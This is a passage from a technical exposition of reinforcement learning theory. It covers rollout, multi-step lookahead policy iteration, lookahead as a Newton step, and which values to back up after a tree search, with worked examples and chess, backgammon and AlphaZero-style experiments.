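Picking the best action is then the greedy step with respect to v_μ. In *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, Bertsekas (2024) describes rollout as a single iteration of policy iteration. The program performs this iteration only in the states it reaches, so the size of the state space doesn't matter. By Howard's theorem, the resulting policy is at least as good as μ in every state.

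The only property of v_μ the proof uses is that T v_μ ≥ v_μ. By the rising chain used earlier, whenever T v ≥ v, the greedy policy for v has value at least T v. The estimate (12, 0) fails this condition because T v is only 10.8 in s1, and the value of its greedy policy there is far less than 12.

Truncating the rollout weakens the guarantee. After m steps of μ the estimate (T_μ)^m v differs from v_μ by at most γ^m ‖v − v_μ‖. Half a page of algebra like that above shows that the new policy can be worse than μ by up to

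2γ^(m+1) ‖v − v_μ‖ / (1 − γ).

Such a loss can occur in the two-state problem. Let the base policy stay in both states, which is worth (0, 10), and let v = (12, 0) again. A rollout of m steps gives s1 the estimate 12 × 0.9^m and s2 the estimate 10 × (1 − 0.9^m). Up to m = 7, the estimate for s1 is higher, so the agent stays in s1 and changes in s2. That policy is worth (0, 1), much less than the base policy. From m = 8 on, the rollout correctly ranks s2 higher, and the new policy is optimal.

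Eight steps of rollout do here what one extra step of lookahead did above. They may still take less computation in a large problem, because an extra step of lookahead multiplies the number of leaves by b, while an extra step of rollout adds one transition per simulation. Bertsekas expects a balance of the two to beat lookahead alone for the same amount of computation, but concedes that this is hard to establish conclusively. However, while lookahead moves the estimate towards v*, rollout moves it towards v_μ, which may be farther from v* than v was. Experiments suggest that more rollout makes the policy worse beyond some problem-dependent length, but there is no analysis for predicting that length.

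Even one step of lookahead can take too much computation if an action has many components. Ten robots with five options each have 5^10, or nearly 10 million, joint actions. Bertsekas's multiagent rollout chooses for one robot at a time, holding the earlier robots to their new choices and the later ones to the base policy. That takes 50 comparisons, and the result is still never worse than the base policy. This is because the joint decision can be split into ten small decisions in a row, which adds states to the problem but keeps the same rewards. Again, the guarantee is only of improvement on μ, and the method may miss improvements that require several robots to change together.

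TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program from the 1990s, is an early example of combining these ideas. Backgammon has more than 10^20 states, and the dice have 21 distinct rolls, so the tree widens too quickly for long lookahead. Tesauro trained a neural network to value positions, and the program at first chose moves by looking one or two steps ahead. The 1996 version added truncated rollouts. The simulated players chose their moves by short lookahead with the same network, which also valued the position where each simulation stopped. In *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, Tesauro and Gregory Galperin tested rollouts with base players that ranged from random play to TD-Gammon itself. They found that rollouts cut the error rate substantially in every case, and by a factor of five or more in some.

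### Policy iteration with deeper lookahead

Rollout and lookahead combine well if the leaf values are exact. The algorithm that Efroni and colleagues call h-PI repeats two steps:

1. Improvement: let π′ be h-greedy with respect to v_π.
2. Evaluation: compute v_π′ exactly, and return to step 1 with π′ in place of π.

With h = 1 this is Howard's algorithm. The proof that no round makes the policy worse needs only the condition from the last section. Since T v_π ≥ v_π, monotonicity gives T u ≥ u ≥ v_π for u = T^(h−1) v_π. The new policy is greedy with respect to u, so

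v_π′ ≥ T u = T^h v_π ≥ v_π.

The convergence rate follows from the same argument as for Howard's algorithm, with T^h in place of T, so each round multiplies the error by at most γ^h. With γ = 0.9 and h = 5, this factor is about 0.59 instead of 0.9.

Efroni and colleagues also extend Scherrer's bound on the number of rounds. For S states and A actions in each, the algorithm stops after at most

S(A − 1) × ⌈ log(1/(1 − γ)) / (h log(1/γ)) ⌉

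rounds. With 100 states, two actions and γ = 0.9, this is 2,200 rounds for h = 1, 500 for h = 5 and 100 for h = 22. It never falls below 100, although a single round is enough once h is large enough.

Fewer rounds do not always reduce the total computation, because each round contains a harder planning problem. Efroni and colleagues measured this trade-off on square grids with γ = 0.97, where one cell gave a reward of 1 and the others gave small random rewards. They counted the simulator calls needed for the algorithm to converge. The depth that needed the fewest calls lay strictly between one step and full planning, and it rose slowly with the size of the grid. These were toy problems with five runs per setting, so the result shows that an intermediate depth can be best, but not which depth to use on other problems.

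They also tested a policy that mixes lookahead depths with geometric weights set by κ, much as λ-policy iteration mixes rollout lengths. This κ-greedy policy is found by solving the original problem with the smaller discount κγ and with (1 − κ)γ v(s′) added to each reward. Setting κ = 0 gives the one-step greedy policy and κ = 1 gives the optimal policy. With exact evaluation, each round multiplies the error by at most γ(1 − κ)/(1 − κγ), which is 0.75 at γ = 0.9 and κ = 2/3. On the grids, the best settings of both h and κ needed fewer simulator calls than λ-policy iteration.

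All of this assumes exact evaluation after every lookahead. Using partial evaluation instead raises the separate problem of which value the program should store.

### Partial steps can make the policy worse

Learning algorithms often move a policy only part of the way towards the greedy one, so that a single bad update does less damage. The mixture (1 − α)π + απ′ follows the greedy policy π′ with probability α at each step and the current policy π otherwise.

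If π′ is one-step greedy with respect to v_π, every such mixture of π and π′ performs at least as well as π. The mixture's Bellman operator is the same mixture of T_π and T_π′, so applying it to v_π gives (1 − α)v_π + αT v_π, which is at least v_π because T v_π ≥ v_π. Applying the operator repeatedly therefore gives a nondecreasing sequence that converges to the mixture's value, so that value is also at least v_π.

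The argument fails for deeper lookahead. An h-greedy π′ satisfies T_π′ u ≥ u for u = T^(h−1) v_π, but T_π′ v_π can be lower than v_π, because the first action of π′ may help only if the agent also acts differently later. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018) proved in *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* that for h > 1, only the full step, α = 1, guarantees improvement in every problem. For a κ-greedy policy, the guarantee holds exactly when α is at least κ.

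Their counterexample is a walk on a tightrope. At the start the agent can wait, for a reward of 0, or step onto the rope. On the rope it can walk on and reach a platform that pays 1 per step forever, or hesitate and fall, which pays −c per step forever. Take c = 3 and γ = 0.9. An agent that always waits and always hesitates has a value of 0 at the start and −27 on the rope. Two-step lookahead finds the plan of stepping on and walking across, worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, and so recommends the confident policy. The mixtures do much worse:

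| Weight α on the confident policy | Value at the start | Value on the rope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | −27 |
| 0.5 | −7.4 | −9 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 8.1 | 9 |

The half-converted agent sometimes steps onto the rope and then hesitates half the time. Any α below c/(1 + c) lowers the value of the start state, so for any α less than 1, a large enough penalty for falling makes the update harmful there. One-step lookahead avoids this problem. It values stepping on from the start at 0.9 × (−27) = −24.3, so the agent keeps waiting there and changes only what it does on the rope. Once it has learned to walk across, it switches to stepping on in the next round.

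Efroni and colleagues' remedy is to use the deeper recommendation only in states where taking the recommended action once and then returning to π is at least as good as following π throughout. In other states, the agent moves towards the one-step greedy action. They proved that an online version of this rule, with κ-greedy lookahead, converges to the optimal policy, but left open whether a method without steady improvement could also converge. In *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case*, Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues (2025) count the failure of partial steps among the limits of lookahead that appear even when a program stores a separate value for every state. This failure matters for any program that trains a network towards the results of a deep search, because training usually moves the network only part of the way.

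### Lookahead as a Newton step

None of these results explains why a program that searches during play is so much stronger than its trained network alone. Bertsekas proposes an explanation based on Newton's method. Policy iteration, as seen earlier, is Newton's method applied to the equation v = T v. A Newton step can start from values that do not belong to any policy, so one-step lookahead from any v, such as the output of a neural network, is also a Newton step, from v to the value v_π of the greedy policy π. The agent attains v_π by playing π, without having to calculate it.

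Lookahead of depth h is a Newton step from T^(h−1) v. Only the first of the h steps, which selects the action to play, is the Newton step, and the other h − 1 are value iterations that improve its starting point. Truncated rollout also changes the starting point, to T^(h−1) (T_μ)^m v. Training supplies v, and the Newton step corrects most of the error in v. In Bertsekas's view, this step largely determines how well the program plays, and training has a secondary role.

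Newton's method is fast near a solution because its error shrinks faster than in proportion, or superlinearly. A continuous problem shows this well. Let the state be a number x. The agent adds any number a to it and receives the reward −(x² + a²), with no discounting. The optimal value is −1.618x². Suppose the leaf values are −Kx². The greedy action is then −Kx/(1 + K), and one step of value iteration replaces K with 1 + K/(1 + K). Starting from K = 0, the errors in the coefficient of x² are:

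| Depth h | K after h − 1 steps of value iteration | Error before the Newton step | Error of the resulting policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1.618 | infinite |
| 2 | 1 | 0.618 | 0.049 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.118 | 0.0010 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.018 | 0.00002 |

From K = 1.5 the Newton step cuts the error by a factor of more than 100, and from K = 1.6 by more than 800. Deeper lookahead helps a lot here because the Newton step magnifies each improvement in the starting point. In the first row, K = 0 assigns no cost to future states, so the agent never moves x and incurs a cost of x² at every step, which one more step of lookahead is enough to prevent.

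### How far the Newton account goes

Bertsekas proves the fast convergence only locally, for starting points close enough to the solution, and calls the corresponding statement for general problems "a plausible result". With finitely many states and actions, T is piecewise linear, so a Newton step from close enough to v* lands exactly on v*. In that case, the result only restates the earlier observation that the greedy policy is optimal once the error is small compared with the gap between the best action and the next best.

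Farther away, a Newton step can increase the error. From the estimate (9, 8.9) in the two-state problem, for example, the error grows from 1.1 to 9. A game like chess has a vast number of positions, and in some of them the second-best move is probably almost as good as the best, so the safe region may be tiny. Nobody has shown that a trained network's estimate falls inside it. Outside it, the general guarantee is the bound derived above, which is only proportional to the error of v, with the factor 2γ^h/(1 − γ). Starting points with T v ≥ v are an exception, since every Newton step from them is an improvement, but an arbitrary network need not satisfy that condition. Chess and Go also have an opponent, and Bertsekas notes that policy iteration may then oscillate.

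Part of the advantage of online play has a simpler explanation. A policy network has to compress the results of search over all positions into one set of weights, which makes it less accurate. A search during play works only on the current position and avoids this loss, as Bertsekas also points out. This would favour searching during play even if the improvement were only proportional.

The effect of search depth could help separate the explanations. If the Newton step accounted for most of AlphaZero's strength in chess, then a single step of exact lookahead with its network should recover much of the strength of the full search. However, Bertsekas says long lookahead is probably the main contributor to the success of AlphaZero and similar chess programs. The two views are compatible if depth brings the starting point into the region where Newton's method is fast, as in the example with x²,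 but for chess this is a conjecture.

Atharva Gundawar, Yuchao Li and Bertsekas tested the idea in practice in *Superior Computer Chess with Model Predictive Control, Reinforcement Learning, and Rollout* (2024). They built a player that tries its possible moves, uses one existing chess engine to predict the opponent's reply, and uses another to evaluate the resulting position. In matches, this player did better than the evaluating engine alone, whether that engine was a top one such as Stockfish or a weaker one. Leaving out the predicted reply reduced the gain, and looking further ahead generally increased it.

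The experiments measured playing strength, and their results support the claim that an exact first step of lookahead can improve even a very strong evaluator. Match scores can't be used to determine whether the error shrank superlinearly, because nobody knows v* for chess. The combined player also runs the evaluating engine on many candidate moves before making one, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

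## Which value to back up after a lookahead search

Policy iteration with an h-step search never makes the policy worse if each new policy is evaluated exactly, but exact evaluation is impractical for a program that learns from play. Modified policy iteration instead follows the new policy for m steps and uses an estimated value for everything after that. With a deeper search, this estimate can come from either the values the search started with or the better values it computed. *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni et al.) shows that, even from a favourable start, ending the rollout in the old values can move the estimates away from the optimal values v*, while ending it in the search's values always brings them closer from the same start.

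### Two ways to end the rollout

A search of depth h from state s uses v to evaluate the states h moves away, then works backwards. When it reaches the children of s, the states one move away, it has computed T^(h−1) v at each of them. One more backup gives T^h v at s, the root of the tree. The h-greedy policy needs only the best first action, so a program that keeps only that action discards these values.

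Let π be h-greedy with respect to v_k. The old-value update follows π for m steps and then uses the stored values:

v_(k+1) = (T_π)^m v_k.

The search-value update follows π for the same m steps and then uses the values from the search:

v_(k+1) = (T_π)^m T^(h−1) v_k.

The two updates are identical when h = 1, where both are modified policy iteration. They are nearly identical when m is very large, since both approach the exact value of π. Otherwise, they are different algorithms. The search-value update amounts to h − 1 iterations of value iteration followed by one round of modified policy iteration.

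This backup also needs no extra searching, because a program following an h-greedy policy already has to search at every state along the rollout. Since T_π T^(h−1) v = T^h v, the program can add the discounted rewards of the first m − 1 moves to the discounted root value of the search at the state it has reached. With m = 1, the new value of s is the root value of the search from s.

### h-greedy consistency

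The convergence proof for modified policy iteration started from values with T v ≥ v. Efroni and colleagues generalise this condition to deeper searches. A pair (v, π) is h-greedy consistent if, in every state,

T_π T^(h−1) v ≥ T^(h−1) v.

If π is h-greedy, the left side is T^h v, so the condition means that the best h-step plan is worth at least as much as the best (h−1)-step plan from every state. By monotonicity, this holds for every h whenever T v ≥ v. It can also hold for some h > 1 when T v ≥ v does not, so consistency is easier to satisfy at greater depth.

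Applying T_π to both sides again and again gives the familiar rising chain:

T^(h−1) v ≤ T^h v ≤ (T_π)² T^(h−1) v ≤ … ≤ v_π ≤ v*.

Setting every value to the lowest possible return secures consistency at the start, just as it secures T v ≥ v. So does subtracting a constant from any v_0, which is now

Δ = (largest value of T^(h−1) v_0 − T_π T^(h−1) v_0 over all states) / (γ^(h−1) (1 − γ)).

In the two-state problem, the estimate v = (12, 0) gives T v = (10.8, 11.8) and T² v = (10.62, 11.62). T v exceeds T² v by 0.18 in both states, so Δ = 0.18/0.09 = 2. Subtracting 2 from both values of v gives (10, −2), which is consistent for h = 2. Meeting the stricter condition T v ≥ v would require subtracting 12.

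### Ending in the old values can increase the error

Suppose (v, π) is h-greedy consistent and π is h-greedy. Efroni and colleagues prove that the old-value update satisfies

‖v* − (T_π)^m v‖ ≤ (γ^m + γ^h) ‖v* − v‖.

To see where the two terms come from, split the error at v_π:

v* − (T_π)^m v = (v* − v_π) + (v_π − (T_π)^m v).

The first bracket is how far the policy falls short of the optimum. By the rising chain, v_π ≥ T^h v, so this shortfall is at most γ^h ‖v* − v‖. The second bracket is the error, relative to v_π, that remains from the old values after m steps of rollout. It equals γ^m times an average of v_π − v over the states where the rollout may end. Since v_π ≤ v*, it is at most γ^m ‖v* − v‖. The new values can also exceed v*, but by at most γ^m ‖v* − v‖, because v* ≥ (T_π)^m v*.

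Nothing in this argument keeps γ^m + γ^h below 1. The table shows the smallest m that does.

| Depth h | Smallest m at γ = 0.9 | Smallest m at γ = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 16 | 390 |
| 5 | 9 | 301 |
| 10 | 5 | 234 |

For λ-weighted rollouts, γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ) replaces γ^m. At γ = 0.9, λ = 2/3 and h = 2, the factor is 0.75 + 0.81 = 1.56.

A bound above 1 might only mean that the proof is crude. Efroni and colleagues rule this out with a four-state problem that attains the bound exactly. For γ = 0.9 and h = 2 it looks like this:

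- **W**, the start. The agent can move to X for a reward of 1.9 or to Z for a reward of 1.
- **X**. The agent can stay or move to Y. Both pay 0.
- **Y**. The agent stays forever and gets 0.
- **Z**. The agent stays forever and gets 1 per step.

The optimal choice in W is to go to Z, which is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Let the estimate v be 0 everywhere except in X, where it is −10. From W, two-step lookahead values going to Z at 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. It values going to X at 1.9 + 0 = 1.9 as well, because the search sees that the agent could leave X for Y and so avoid the −10. In X, staying and leaving also tie, since the agent could leave one step later. Suppose the policy breaks both ties badly by going to X and staying there. One round with m = 1 gives:

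| State | v* | v | T v | After the old-value update | After the search-value update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| W | 10 | 0 | 1 | −7.1 | 1.9 |
| X | 0 | −10 | 0 | −9 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |

The old-value update raises the largest error from 10 to 17.1, which is (0.9 + 0.81) × 10. The search chose X because it had corrected X's value from −10 to 0, but the evaluation still used −10. Using the search's values instead reduces the largest error to 8.1.

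The failure doesn't depend on ties, since a reward of 1.91 for moving to X and 0.001 for staying there would make both bad choices strictly preferred and hardly change the numbers. It also occurs even though the initial values v satisfy the stricter condition T v ≥ v. With one-step lookahead, that condition also gives T_π v ≥ v, so the values can only rise. With deeper lookahead, it guarantees only T_π T^(h−1) v ≥ T^(h−1) v, and T_π v can be lower than v, as it is in W. Partial policy steps were harmful in the tightrope example for the same reason.

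### Ending in the search's values

For the search-value update, the rising chain does almost all the work. The new values (T_π)^m T^(h−1) v are one of the terms in the chain, so they lie between T^h v and v*. Therefore

‖v* − (T_π)^m T^(h−1) v‖ ≤ ‖v* − T^h v‖ ≤ γ^h ‖v* − v‖.

This holds for every m ≥ 1. A λ-weighted rollout averages terms that all lie between T^h v and v*, so the average also lies between them, and the same bound holds for every λ.

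The next round also starts from a consistent pair, because the new values v_1 satisfy T v_1 ≥ v_1, which implies consistency at every depth. This inequality follows from the same argument as for modified policy iteration, with T^(h−1) v as the starting point. After k rounds the error is at most γ^(kh) times the initial error. If the initial pair isn't consistent, the values still converge to v*. The proof subtracts Δ, as with modified policy iteration, but the program doesn't need to.

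Longer rollouts do not improve the guarantee. In the four-state problem, the chosen policy collects 1.9 on its first move and nothing afterwards, so the search-value update gives W the value 1.9, an error of 8.1, for every m. But once the search always finds an optimal policy, each round of this update multiplies the error by at most γ^(m+h−1), because all m + h − 1 steps then follow optimal actions. The old-value update has the weaker bound γ^m, because it uses the same search to choose actions but advances the values only m steps per round.

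Efroni and colleagues call the result a γ^h contraction, meaning that the distance to v* shrinks. When m is above 1, a small change in v can still switch the policy and move two runs further apart, as in ordinary modified policy iteration.

### Whether the old-value update still converges

An update that sometimes increases the error may still converge to v*. In the four-state problem, the search after the bad round recommends going from W to Z. The old-value errors are 17.1, 8.1 and 7.29 over the first three rounds, then keep falling by a tenth per round. The search-value errors are 8.1, 6.56 and 5.31. Efroni and colleagues proved that the old-value update need not contract, but they say they did not prove that it can fail to converge. It would fail only if harmful policy changes recurred forever, and they give no problem in which that happens.

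For very deep searches, convergence follows from bounds already derived. An h-greedy policy loses at most 2γ^h/(1 − γ) times the error of v, whether or not the pair is consistent, and the rollout leaves at most γ^m times that error. So the old-value update brings the values closer to v* in every round, from any start, if

γ^m + 2γ^h/(1 − γ) < 1.

This asks for a lot of depth. At γ = 0.97 and m = 15, h has to be at least 171.

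### Adding errors

Efroni and colleagues also allow both steps of the search-value update to go wrong. The evaluation error ε is the most by which any new value misses (T_π)^m T^(h−1) v_k. The improvement error δ is the most by which the chosen policy falls short of the h-greedy one, so that T_π T^(h−1) v_k ≥ T^h v_k − δ. In the long run, the loss of the policy satisfies

‖v* − v_π‖ ≤ (2γ^h ε + δ) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ^h)).

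In each round, the proof lowers the stored values by a constant large enough to keep the pair consistent despite the errors. One round then multiplies the remaining error by at most γ^h and adds at most (2γ^h ε + δ)/(1 − γ). Over all rounds, these contributions form a geometric series, which gives the factor 1/(1 − γ^h). The evaluation error is multiplied by an additional γ^h because the next search looks h steps ahead before using any stored value.

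At γ = 0.97, depth reduces both multipliers:

| Depth h | Multiplier of ε | Multiplier of δ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2,156 | 1,111 |
| 5 | 405 | 236 |
| 10 | 187 | 127 |
| 20 | 79 | 73 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 35 |

Increasing h from 1 to 10 divides the multiplier of ε by about 11.5 and that of δ by almost 9. As the depth grows without limit, the multiplier of ε goes to zero, but that of δ never falls below 1/(1 − γ), or about 33.

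However, the table treats ε and δ as fixed while h grows, which may not hold when the search budget is fixed. If each position has 30 moves, a budget of 1,000 leaf evaluations covers a full tree of depth two, which has 900 leaves, but only a tiny part of a tree of depth ten. If the improvement error is more than nine times as large at depth ten as at depth one, it contributes more to the bound at depth ten. An incomplete search also makes T^(h−1) v inaccurate. Since the search-value update stores numbers computed from those values, an error of η in them can increase ε by as much as γ^m η. Willemsen, Baier and Kaisers describe the same difficulty in Monte Carlo tree search in *Value targets in off-policy AlphaZero*. The search spreads a limited number of simulations over the tree, and each step down rests on fewer simulations than the one before, so values from deep in the tree are noisier.

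### Tests on a grid

Efroni and colleagues compared the two updates on the kind of grid they had used to test policy iteration with deeper lookahead. One cell had a reward of 1, and the others had rewards between −0.1 and 0.1. They again set γ = 0.97 and counted simulator calls. Each run started from random values and ended when every value was within 10^(−7) of v*.

At h = 1 the two updates are identical, so their results coincide. At greater depths the old-value update needed up to about ten times as many calls as the search-value update, and the gap narrowed as the rollout length m grew. Efroni and colleagues attribute this to the γ^m term in their bound, which vanishes for long rollouts. The rates once the policy is optimal suggest much the same pattern. The search-value update then advances m + h − 1 steps per round and the old-value update m steps, a ratio of 10 for h = 10 and m = 1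 but only 1.6 for h = 10 and m = 15.

All of these runs converged, including those with the old-value update, although the searches were at most about 15 steps deep. The best rollout length increased with search depth, and Efroni and colleagues left this trade-off for later analysis.

A further set of runs added random noise between −0.3 and 0.3 to every new value, kept the search exact and stopped after 4 million simulator calls. Deeper search improved the final policies with both updates, but more so with the search-value update, especially for short rollouts. These results agree with the direction of the error bound but barely test its size, because the bound allows a loss of 56 for ε = 0.3 and h = 10, while the worst policy on such a grid can lose at most about 37. The measured losses were mostly between about 0.1 and 10.

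The grids are small enough for a table of values, and the experiment doesn't involve fitting a network. For larger problems, the evidence comes from chess programs, where the same choice arose long before the theorem.

### TDLeaf and other chess programs

Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, in *TDLeaf(λ)* (1999), tried both options in their chess program KnightCap. KnightCap evaluated a position as a weighted sum of its features and adjusted the weights after each game using temporal differences with λ = 0.7. In the TD-directed variant, a game-tree search chose the moves, but the temporal differences compared the direct evaluations of successive positions, which corresponds to the old-value update. In TDLeaf, the temporal differences compared the search values of successive positions. A search value in chess is the evaluation of the leaf at the end of the best line of play for both sides, so TDLeaf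 adjusts the weights to change the evaluation of that leaf.

KnightCap started with sensible values for the pieces and zero for everything else, and played on an internet chess server. With TDLeaf, its rating rose from 1650 to 2110, about the level of a US master, in 308 games. With TD-directed, it rose by 200 points in 300 games. The ratings had a standard deviation of about 50 points, so the difference between the two methods is probably real.

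The reason for the difference is less clear. Efroni and colleagues see their theorem as an explanation, because TDLeaf uses the values from the search. Baxter and colleagues instead argued that the evaluation function has to evaluate the leaves of a search, which include many strange positions that rarely occur in games, and that TDLeaf trains it on such positions. They left open whether TDLeaf converges. In backgammon, neither method measurably improved a network that ordinary temporal-difference learning had already trained for 270,000 games.

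The program's rise to master level also depended on other parts of its training. In *KnightCap*, a companion paper by Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, the program gained only about 300 points in more than 1,000 games when every weight started at the value of a pawn. A version that learned by playing against itself scored 11% in a match against the version that had learned online. To avoid learning to expect blunders, the program also ignored most improvements in its position that followed an opponent's move it had not predicted.

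Veness, Silver and colleagues, in *Bootstrapping from Game Tree Search*, provide a comparison that helps separate the two explanations. Their program learned chess from random weights by playing against itself, with several learning rules:

| Learning rule | What it adjusts | Target | Best rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | nothing | none | 250 |
| TDLeaf | leaf of the best line | search value at the program's next turn | 1068 |
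| RootStrap | root | its own search value | 1362 |
| TreeStrap, full search | every position inside the tree | its own search value | 1807 |
| TreeStrap, pruned search | every position inside the tree | search value, or a bound on it | 2157 |

These ratings are relative to the untrained program and don't correspond to human ones. RootStrap most closely matches the search-value update, with m = 1, because it moves the value of the root towards T^h v. It did better than TDLeaf although it trains only on positions from games, so training on leaves can't fully explain good results. RootStrap's target also has the advantage of not depending on the moves played next, which may be poor early in self-play. TreeStrap makes the fullest use of the search's by-products, since a position j moves below the root gets its own target, T^(h−j) v. Its large lead shows how much a program can gain by training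 on positions inside the tree. The pruned version skips branches that can't affect the choice of move, which allows deeper searches in the same time.

*Giraffe* (Lai, 2015) combined TDLeaf with a neural network. Training used 5 million starting positions from computer games, each altered by one random legal move. From each position, the program played 12 moves against itself and added up the changes in its search value, weighting a change t moves later by 0.7^t. The network started with only rough values for the pieces. In about three days, its score on a test of strategic understanding rose from about 6,000 to 9,500 out of 15,000. Together with a second network that guided the search, it played at about the level of an International Master. Efroni and colleagues cite this success in support of backing up search values. But Lai didn't train a version with the old-value update for comparison,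 so Giraffe shows only that search values can work well with a neural network.

The theorem covers a single decision-maker with a table of values. Chess adds an opponent, and updating feature weights or a neural network changes the values of many positions at once.

### Search values and finished games

Game programs can also store neither estimate and train on the result of the finished game. AlphaGo Zero does this, and Efroni and colleagues suggest that it might improve by using values from its search. A game result involves no bootstrapping, so it doesn't carry over errors from the old values. But it measures the policy that played the game, including the random moves the program made to explore.

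Willemsen and colleagues argue that these exploratory moves bias the stored values, because the program doesn't make them in competition. They compared four training targets for AlphaZero: the game result, the average value at the root of the search, the target from A0C (a version of AlphaZero for continuous action spaces), and a greedy backup, which follows the most-visited moves down the tree and uses the value where they end. In a small problem with a table of values, training on the greedy backup found the optimal policy, but training on the game result did not. In Connect Four and Breakthrough, a board game with pawn-like pieces, all three alternatives gave faster training and stronger play than the game result.

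Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, removed the tree search from training. Their program computes the value of the best move after one step of lookahead, T v, and fits a neural network to it. They compared it with their own version of AlphaZero, trained on game results, in Connect Four and in Hex on a 7 × 7 board. Perfect solvers exist for both games, so they could measure the error of the learned values. The one-step targets gave more accurate values in both games, even when AlphaZero used 512 simulations per move.

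Putting the new values into AlphaZero's search, with the same policy network and number of simulations, also reduced the search's mistakes. The program with one-step lookahead evaluates at most 7 positions per move in Connect Four and 49 in Hex. In direct matches against the 512-simulation AlphaZero, scored from −1 to 1, it lost narrowly in Connect Four (−0.09) and won in Hex (0.38).

This is good evidence that a target that includes a maximum can work better than the result of a finished game. It doesn't show which difference between the two targets matters most, because the one-step target also removes the effect of exploratory moves and much of the randomness of a complete game. On Othello and 9 × 9 Go, the program with one-step lookahead lost to MiniZero, an independent AlphaZero-style program that used 200 simulations per move. But MiniZero played better when the same search used the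 one-step program's learned values instead of MiniZero's own.

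## How evaluation and search errors accumulate

Game programs fit their values to samples and choose moves by incomplete searches, so they make errors in every round. Approximate modified policy iteration adds both kinds of error to the algorithm. Let π_k be the policy of round k and T_k its Bellman operator. The round has two steps:

1. Improvement: choose π_k so that T_k v_(k−1) ≥ T v_(k−1) − δ in every state.
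2. Evaluation: set v_k = (T_k)^m v_(k−1) + ε_k, where the error ε_k is at most ε in absolute value in every state.

Scherrer and colleagues analysed this scheme in 2012, and Scherrer, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Approximate Modified Policy Iteration and its Application to the Game of Tetris*, extended the analysis and the experiments. They proved that in the long run the policy's loss satisfies

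‖v* − v_π‖ ≤ (2γε + δ) / (1 − γ)².

The error bound for search-value backups reduces to the same expression at depth h = 1.

### A proof without contraction

For value iteration (m = 1) with an exact greedy step, contraction is enough to bound the error. Each round shrinks the existing error by a factor of γ and adds at most ε, so the values end up within ε/(1 − γ) of v*. By the lookahead bound with h = 1, which Rawat credits to Singh and Yee, the greedy policy loses at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times that error, or 2γε/(1 − γ)². Proofs for policy iteration rely on rising values instead. As shown earlier, neither argument works when m is between the value iteration and policy iteration cases.

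Scherrer and colleagues follow three quantities through the rounds. Write w_k = (T_k)^m v_(k−1) for the new values before the evaluation error.

- The distance to the optimum is v* − w_k.
- The gap between the computed values and the policy's true value is w_k − v_(π_k).
- The Bellman residual is v_k − T_(k+1) v_k, the amount by which one step of the next policy lowers the values.

The loss is the sum of the distance and the gap. The residual is included because the error-free proof relied on the condition T v ≥ v. With an exact greedy step, this condition holds if and only if the residual is nowhere positive. Errors can violate the condition again in every round, and the residual measures by how much.

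Let B, D and G be long-run upper bounds on the residual, the distance and the gap. The residual comes first. The new policy is within δ of greedy, so T_(k+1) v_k is at least T_k v_k − δ, and the residual is at most v_k − T_k v_k + δ. Replacing v_k by w_k changes this by at most (1 + γ)ε. Finally, w_k − T_k w_k is γ^m times an average of the previous residual, because T_k has acted m times on both terms. So each round multiplies the old residual by at most γ^m and adds at most (1 + γ)ε + δ, which gives

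B = ((1 + γ)ε + δ) / (1 − γ^m).

The gap is the difference between applying T_k m times and applying it forever. The first application lowers the values by at most B, the next by at most γB, and so on. Only those after the m-th count, so

G = γ^m B / (1 − γ).

For the distance, the first application of the new policy's operator brings the values to within γD + γε + δ of v*. The other m − 1 applications can lower them by a further γB + … + γ^(m−1)B. In the long run this gives

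D = [ γε + δ + B(γ − γ^m)/(1 − γ) ] / (1 − γ).

Every term containing m cancels in the sum D + G, leaving (2γε + δ)/(1 − γ)². The table shows the parts of the sum as multiples of ε for γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.

| m | Residual B | Distance D | Gap G | Loss D + G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 19 | 9 | 171 | 180 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 129 | 51 | 180 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 170 | 10 | 180 |
| unlimited | 1.9 | 180 | 0 | 180 |

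The rollout length doesn't change the guaranteed bound on the policy's total loss relative to v*, but it affects how that loss can arise. With short rollouts, the computed values can't fall far below v*, but they may greatly overstate the policy's true value. Long rollouts make the computed values accurate for the policy, though the computed and true values may both be far below v*.

A finer version of the argument tracks each round's error separately. An evaluation error from i rounds ago enters the bound with weight 2γ^i/(1 − γ), so old errors fade, but slowly when γ is near 1. At γ = 0.99, an error from 100 rounds ago still has 37% of the weight of the most recent one.

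### What the bound is worth

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, so that all values lie between 0 and 100. Let every search be exact and every evaluation accurate to within 0.01, a ten-thousandth of the range. The bound then allows a loss of

2 × 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 198.

No policy can lose more than 100, so this bound guarantees nothing. It becomes informative only when ε falls below about 0.005, and guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 requires an ε of 0.00005. Search errors add about half as much to the bound, because they are multiplied by 10,000 instead of 19,800.

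Most of the potential loss comes from errors accumulating over repeated rounds. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that is greedy with respect to values within 0.01 of v* loses at most 1.98 relative to the optimal policy. But an error of 0.01 in every round can add up to an error of 1 in the values, and the greedy policy can then lose up to 198.

### An example that attains the bound

*Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies* (Lesner and Scherrer, 2013) showed that the evaluation term cannot be improved for any m, so a better proof would not reduce this large number. The paper's construction generalises a textbook example by Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis for policy iteration. *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer and Lesner, 2012) had already extended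 that example to value iteration.

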